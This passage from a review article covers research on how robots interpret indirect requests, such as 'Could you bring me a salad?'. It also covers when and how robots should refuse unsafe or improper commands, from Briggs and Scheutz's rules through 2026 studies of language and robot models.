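Briggs and Scheutz presented the argument to the public in a Scientific American article at the end of 2016. They wrote that the main problem was that the people who build robots and give them orders are fallible. They imagined a distracted owner who tells a household robot to pour olive oil on the salad, not realising that the robot is still beside a hot stove. They also imagined a robot looking after an elderly woman in a park. The woman falls asleep, a prankster orders the robot to fetch a pizza, and it leaves her there alone.

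Under the 2015 rules, the robot would refuse the prankster, who is not its superior. The rules would prevent the kitchen fire only if someone had given the robot a rule about oil and hot stoves and it could tell where it was, which is much harder than detecting the edge of a table.

Mirsky (2016), in *Getting Robots to Say No*, interviewed Briggs about the article. Briggs said that much research aims to give robots new abilities and let people use them through ordinary language, but that it isn't always appropriate for a robot to do what it can do. Mirsky asked whether soldiers' duty to question illegal orders offered a model. Briggs pointed to Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", a proposed mechanism that would check a military robot's use of lethal force against the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Briggs didn't rule out a threat from superintelligent machines, but considered it a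 longer-term concern and thought nearer problems in robot ethics deserved attention first.

In one of those problems, a passenger who is running late tells a driverless car to go faster than is safe. Briggs observed that the passenger clearly doesn't intend to have an accident. They may not know about a hazard, or they may be willing to take more risk than the car's designers would accept. If the passenger doesn't know that the road is icy, a refusal that mentions the ice may change their mind. If they know and insist anyway, the 2015 rule would still have the car refuse, because it permits a robot to leave an unsafe goal undone even when a superior wants it done.

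## 2017 to 2026: experiments with people and newer methods

In 2013 Briggs and Scheutz weren't sure that people would use indirect requests with a robot that was plainly their subordinate. Briggs, Williams and Scheutz (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Understand Indirect Speech Acts in Task-Based Interactions*, studied the question experimentally and found that people tend to phrase directives to robots indirectly, especially where social conventions are strong. They also presented mechanisms for inferring what such utterances mean, and showed that the mechanisms could handle every indirect speech act found in the experiments, along with other common forms of request.

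That result doesn't show how well the robot would handle new forms of request, because programmers who have a list of utterances can write a rule for each form on it. A harder test would be to finish the rules first, then collect requests from new people and count how many the robot understood.

### How often people ask indirectly

*Thank You for Sharing that Interesting Fact!* (Williams, Thames and colleagues, 2018) reported an experiment in two settings, a restaurant and a demolition site. The 2017 article had already included a preliminary analysis of the restaurant data, so the two papers aren't independent evidence.

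The 49 participants, aged 19 to 69, believed they were testing a robot's language abilities, but this was a Wizard-of-Oz experiment in which a trained operator in a nearby room controlled the robot, a small wheeled machine with a synthetic voice. About half the participants ordered three courses from it in a mock restaurant, where customers normally say things like "Could I get a Coke?" The others had it knock down three coloured towers of cans, a task people have no customary way of requesting.

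In each setting, the robot acted on indirect requests for about half of the participants and took them literally for the rest. Williams and colleagues prepared literal replies for eight kinds of indirect request derived from Searle's theory. If a participant asked "Could you bring me a salad?", the robot answered "Yes, I am able to do that. Please tell me your order." If the participant said "I'll have a salad," it thanked them for "that interesting prediction". The robot always acted on direct commands and bare phrases such as "red tower".

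Participants made 295 task-related utterances, 52% of which were indirect. This figure may overstate how often people speak indirectly, because anyone the robot misunderstands has to ask again, which adds to the count. When Williams and colleagues averaged each participant's share of indirect utterances, they got 46%. They compared these figures with the 6.9% of words that speech recognisers then got wrong on a standard test, an error rate that researchers generally considered too high for natural conversation with a robot. A robot that couldn't understand indirect requests would fail far more often than that.

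On average, 75% of a person's utterances were indirect in the restaurant task, compared with 16% in the tower task. People in the tower group varied so much that Williams and colleagues did not consider frequent use confirmed there. So Briggs and Scheutz had some reason for their doubt in 2013, at least about unfamiliar jobs in which one party gives the orders.

Afterwards, participants rated how appropriate various wordings were on a scale from 1 to 10. Questions like "Could you...?" had a median of 10 in the restaurant and 6 with the towers, and questions like "Could I get...?" had medians of 9.5 and 1. But direct commands had a median of 10 overall, with no significant difference between the settings. If the restaurant customers had avoided commands to be polite, they should have rated them as less appropriate. Williams and colleagues concluded that people had used the customary phrases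 of a restaurant, but had not necessarily adopted its standards of politeness. The 2013 architecture doesn't separate custom from politeness when it chooses the robot's words, because it uses indirect forms to reduce face threat.

Bennett, Williams and colleagues, in *Differences in Interaction Patterns and Perception for Teleoperated and Autonomous Humanoid Robots*, compared how people speak to robots and to other people. Each of 33 participants taught both a person and a humanoid robot to rearrange the objects in a room. A person always operated the robot, but the experimenters told some participants that it was autonomous and others that someone was operating it. They found no difference in the share of directives that participants phrased indirectly.

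They did find a hint of a difference between the groups when they counted the participants who used any indirect directives at all. In the group that believed the robot was autonomous, 12 of 17 did so with the person and only 5 with the robot. In the other group, 8 of 16 did so with the person and 9 with the robot. This pattern fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053), and the study is too small to show whether people are blunter with a robot they think is autonomous.

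### When the robot takes requests literally

In the 2018 experiment, participants needed a median of 6 utterances to finish the task when the robot took indirect requests literally, and 4 when it understood them. Each participant had three orders to give, so even one or two indirect requests could account for the gap, and Williams and colleagues cautioned that it might not persist in longer interactions. Their paper gives the same test statistic for this comparison and the one between the restaurant and the towers, which suggests that one was copied by mistake.

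Participants also gave the robot that understood indirect requests better ratings on ten questions, including how easy it was to interact with (a median of 10 against 8) and how well it understood them (10 against 7). The robot that took them literally still got favourable ratings on all ten.

One restaurant customer made about ten indirect requests for a glass of water, from "Can I have one water?" to "Can you go inside and get the water for me?" The robot kept confirming that this was allowed or that it was able to do it. When the customer finally said "My order is water," the robot fetched a card representing the drink. The customer then ordered cake and noodles in the same way.

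Williams and colleagues had expected people to prefer indirect requests even with a robot that couldn't understand them, but concluded that their results did not support this. People kept trying indirect forms, but once they found a phrasing that worked they stuck to it, and they might never have used indirect forms if they had been told at the start that only commands would work. Seven participants, all of whom had used the robot that took requests literally, said they would be more direct another time, and one planned to speak "very literally, not like a human."

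This suggests that telling users to give commands could be an easier alternative to building a robot that understands indirect requests. *Can you pass that tool?* (Zhang, Ratnayake and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that people who use voice assistants already simplify their sentences and fall back on commands and keywords to avoid being misunderstood. But a restaurant can't train every customer, and Williams and colleagues questioned whether robots that don't understand indirect requests should serve untrained users at all.

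Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether understanding also matters when a person and a robot do manual work together. Their 36 participants each did three tasks with TIAGo, a robot with a head and one arm. They built a structure from foam bricks, sorted cubes by texture and version, and polished a six-sided block that the robot held and turned. Only the participant knew the goal at first and had to explain it to the robot. An experimenter behind a one-way mirror moved the arm. Another sat in plain view beside the emergency button, apparently as a safety guard, and chose what the robot said.

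For half the participants, the robot acted on indirect requests. For the other half, it acted only on imperatives. It answered "Can you move it to here please?" with "Yes, I can do that" and stayed still. After each job, participants rated how smoothly the team worked, whether they and the robot shared a goal, how far they trusted its performance, and how human-like it seemed. The robot that understood did better on all four. Expressed as odds, the estimates are:

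| Rating | Odds of a higher rating when the robot understood | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness of teamwork | 2.6 times | 1.2 to 5.8 |
| Shared goal | 10 times | 2.8 to 36 |
| Trust in performance | 3.0 times | 1.1 to 7.9 |
| Human-likeness | 15 times | 4.0 to 56 |

The intervals are wide, so the study establishes the direction of the effects much better than their size. All four effects are also in participants' opinions. Participants felt that they worked better with the robot that understood, but their ratings don't measure whether they finished sooner or made fewer mistakes. The comparison was also harsh on the robot that acted only on imperatives. When a participant polishing the block said "And the last one," that robot did not respond, whereas a real robot with limited language might at least ask what the person meant.

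In interviews, participants most often gave politeness as their reason for asking indirectly, and "Can you...?" was their usual polite form. One added that an indirect request gives a teammate the option to refuse. Based on the interviews, Zhang and colleagues warned that indirect requests suit some tasks better than others and can reduce trust when used in the wrong place.

### Rules that take account of context

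These experiments show what people gain when a hidden human interprets their requests. The software Briggs and his colleagues built uses stored rules instead, and the main objection to these is that someone must write each one and foresee the contexts in which it applies. Sarathy and colleagues, from the same Tufts laboratory, made this criticism in 2020. They argued that the rules in the 2015 and 2017 systems generally don't weigh several aspects of context together. They also argued that each rule combines its reasoning into a single step, so it doesn't carry over to other settings and does little to explain why the robot understood an utterance as it did.

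To study how context changes meaning, they searched by hand through more than 15,000 utterances from three collections of people directing a partner or a robot, looking for pairs with the same or nearly the same wording in which only one utterance was an indirect request. They found 20. Such pairs are hard to spot, but finding so few also suggests that a fixed rule for each form would have been right most of the time in these collections, although it could not have identified the exceptions.

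Sarathy and colleagues then wrote a program that treats "Can you do A?" as a request only if four conditions hold. The speaker must want the hearer to do A, and must believe that the hearer is able, willing and obligated to do it. The conditions in Briggs and Scheutz's 2015 system, by contrast, concern what the robot can and should actually do. A robot can't observe a speaker's beliefs, so the program infers them from evidence such as the speaker's role, the earlier conversation and what the speaker has seen.

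A new owner might ask the robot, "Can you carry a tray?" If the owner has never seen it carry anything, the robot has no reason to think the owner believes it can, so it should just answer the question. But if the owner watched it carry a tray that morning, the robot can infer that the owner already knows the answer, and it should pick up the tray if the other conditions hold.

The program uses a form of logic programming in which new facts can overturn earlier conclusions. Sarathy and colleagues revised it until it handled all 20 pairs, so, as with the 2017 article, it is unclear how well it would handle new cases. It also covers only questions, and they left connecting it to a robot for later.

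Another remedy is to have the robot learn its rules. According to Zhang and colleagues, the 2020 work of Wen and colleagues and the 2015 system of Williams, Briggs and colleagues use a probabilistic algorithm to learn social and cultural norms, infer intentions and ask for clarification. With learning, the programmer would not have to write every rule, but the robot would still need experience of how people use each form in each kind of situation.

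### Language models

Large language models learn the conventional forms from their training text, without hand-written rules. *ConceptBot* (2025) shows how much expectations have changed. It sorts its test instructions for a household robot into unambiguous, ambiguous and implicit ones, and it classes a conventional indirect request, "Can you throw away the apple and bring me a coke," as unambiguous. The implicit ones are hints such as "I am thirsty and very, very hungry." SayCan, an earlier system that uses a language model to choose a robot's actions, often did too little or left the job incomplete when given these hints.

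The 2013 system also had trouble with such hints when they opened a conversation. In *Affordance-Aware Interactive Decision-Making and Execution for Ambiguous Instructions* (2026), Xu, Lan and colleagues address this problem with a system that combines language and vision. When someone says "I'm thirsty," the robot explores its surroundings for cups or drinks and works out which objects would help. One part of the system reasons about the request while a faster part handles execution.

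*Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (2025) tested earlier language models with multiple-choice questions and found that most did significantly worse on indirect speech than on direct speech. The best model, Claude 3 Opus, which is now several generations old, did slightly better on indirect speech, as people did.

Newer models can err in the opposite direction by reading too much into an instruction. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) gave models incomplete building instructions. When the speaker relied on context, GPT chose the reading suggested by context in 98% of cases, Claude in 92.4% and Gemini in 88.8%. When the speaker meant only what the words said, this reading was often wrong. Even when feedback pointed to a likely error, Claude chose it in 92.4% of cases, GPT in 79% and Gemini in 70%. These instructions were incomplete rather than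 indirect, but a robot with the same tendency might mistake a real question about its abilities for a request, as a robot following a crude stored rule would.

A robot also has to connect the words to objects and movements. Many robots now do this with vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and instructions into movements. *RoboIRGBench* (2026) rewrote explicit instructions so that the robot had to infer which object the speaker meant, but kept the task the same. Models that had done well on the explicit instructions did noticeably worse on the rewritten ones. Adding a stronger vision-language model helped in several cases, but significant failures remained. In *VagueBench* (2026), a robot carried out a washing task correctly when the instruction included "in the sink", but chose related objects such as the tap when those words were missing.

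Some of these failures have nothing to do with indirectness. *RoboFollow* (2026) tested a leading robot model, π0.5, on a physical robot with instructions from its training and with new instructions about the same objects. The model succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts with the familiar instructions and 6 of 40 with the new ones. The two sets weren't matched for difficulty, so the drop is only a rough measure. But it shows that a robot trained on many examples, like one given many rules, can cope with the instructions its designers collected and fail on others.

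Stored rules still have some practical advantages. *Talk to Act* (2026) lists delay, cost, privacy and the need for a network connection as obstacles to running the largest language models on robots, and a stored rule for "Can you get me a coffee?" avoids all of them.

### Wording a refusal

A robot that decides against a request needs to say so in a way that people accept. In *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, Briggs and colleagues reviewed experiments in which participants told a Nao robot to knock down towers of cans, including one it had apparently just built. When told to knock down its own tower, the robot protested and eventually showed signs of distress, but it complied if participants persisted past three refusals. Nearly all participants who gave this order while other towers were standing sent the robot to one of those first. Between a third and a half of participants ended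 the task before the robot ran out of refusals. The experiments show that people may heed a robot's protest, but because a hidden operator controlled the robot, they don't show that a robot could tell when to protest.

For the wording of refusals, Briggs and colleagues relied on a study in which 58 people watched videos of a robot called Pepper teaching two people to play the board game Battleship. One player leaves the room, and the other asks Pepper for a hint on how to win or asks it to check the absent player's wallet for money. Pepper replies either with a question, such as "Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?", or with a rebuke, such as "You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!" The milder reply is itself an indirect speech act, since it expresses disapproval by asking a question.

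Viewers found the harshness of Pepper's reply appropriate only when it matched the offence. They thought the rebuke was much too harsh for the player who wanted a hint and the question too mild for the one who wanted Pepper to look in the wallet, though the evidence for the second judgement was weaker. Pepper's likeability fell clearly only when it rebuked the player over the hint, so Briggs and colleagues suggested that a robot in doubt should choose the milder wording. A second study, with 118 people, complicated this advice by finding that men liked a male-presenting robot more after it refused strongly but liked a female-presenting one less.

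Briggs and colleagues cite work by Williams and Jackson indicating that a robot may have a bad influence on the speaker and on bystanders merely by asking for clarification of an improper request, even if it doesn't agree to it. This is a problem for systems that ask whenever they are unsure what someone meant. For example, "Do you want me to look in the wallet?" is a sensible way to check what the speaker meant, but it may suggest that the robot is willing to look.

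Briggs and colleagues argued against using end-to-end neural dialogue systems in morally sensitive settings, because people are sensitive to wording. Such a system produces its reply directly from the conversation, with no separate step that represents norms or predicts how people will take the words. They named GPT-3, a 2020 language model, and described such models as recombining snippets of training text without regard to whether the result was accurate or moral. They preferred software that explicitly models how listeners will interpret a reply, but suggested that a robot might still learn to improve its phrasing from human examples and feedback.

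The Battleship study supports the premise that wording matters, but it doesn't test the conclusion, because no language model wrote Pepper's replies. The description of GPT-3 also fits current models poorly. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, the 2026 models used context to work out what a speaker had left unsaid, without examples or instructions for doing so. That weakens the claim that a system needs hand-built pragmatic rules to take account of what people mean. But their persistence with the literal speaker is a reason for caution, and understanding an instruction is a different skill from judging how a refusal will sound. A fair test would have current models reply to the requests for a hint and for a look in the wallet, and have people rate the replies as they rated Pepper's.

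Briggs and colleagues also objected in 2021 that a system with no explicit norms can't justify a decision by citing the norm behind it. A language model can now write a fluent reason for refusing, but that reason may not be what led it to refuse. When the Nao at the table edge said "But, it is unsafe," it was reporting the belief that had blocked the goal. A designer could combine the methods, using explicit rules to decide whether to refuse and to supply the reason, and a language model to word that reason to suit the listener.
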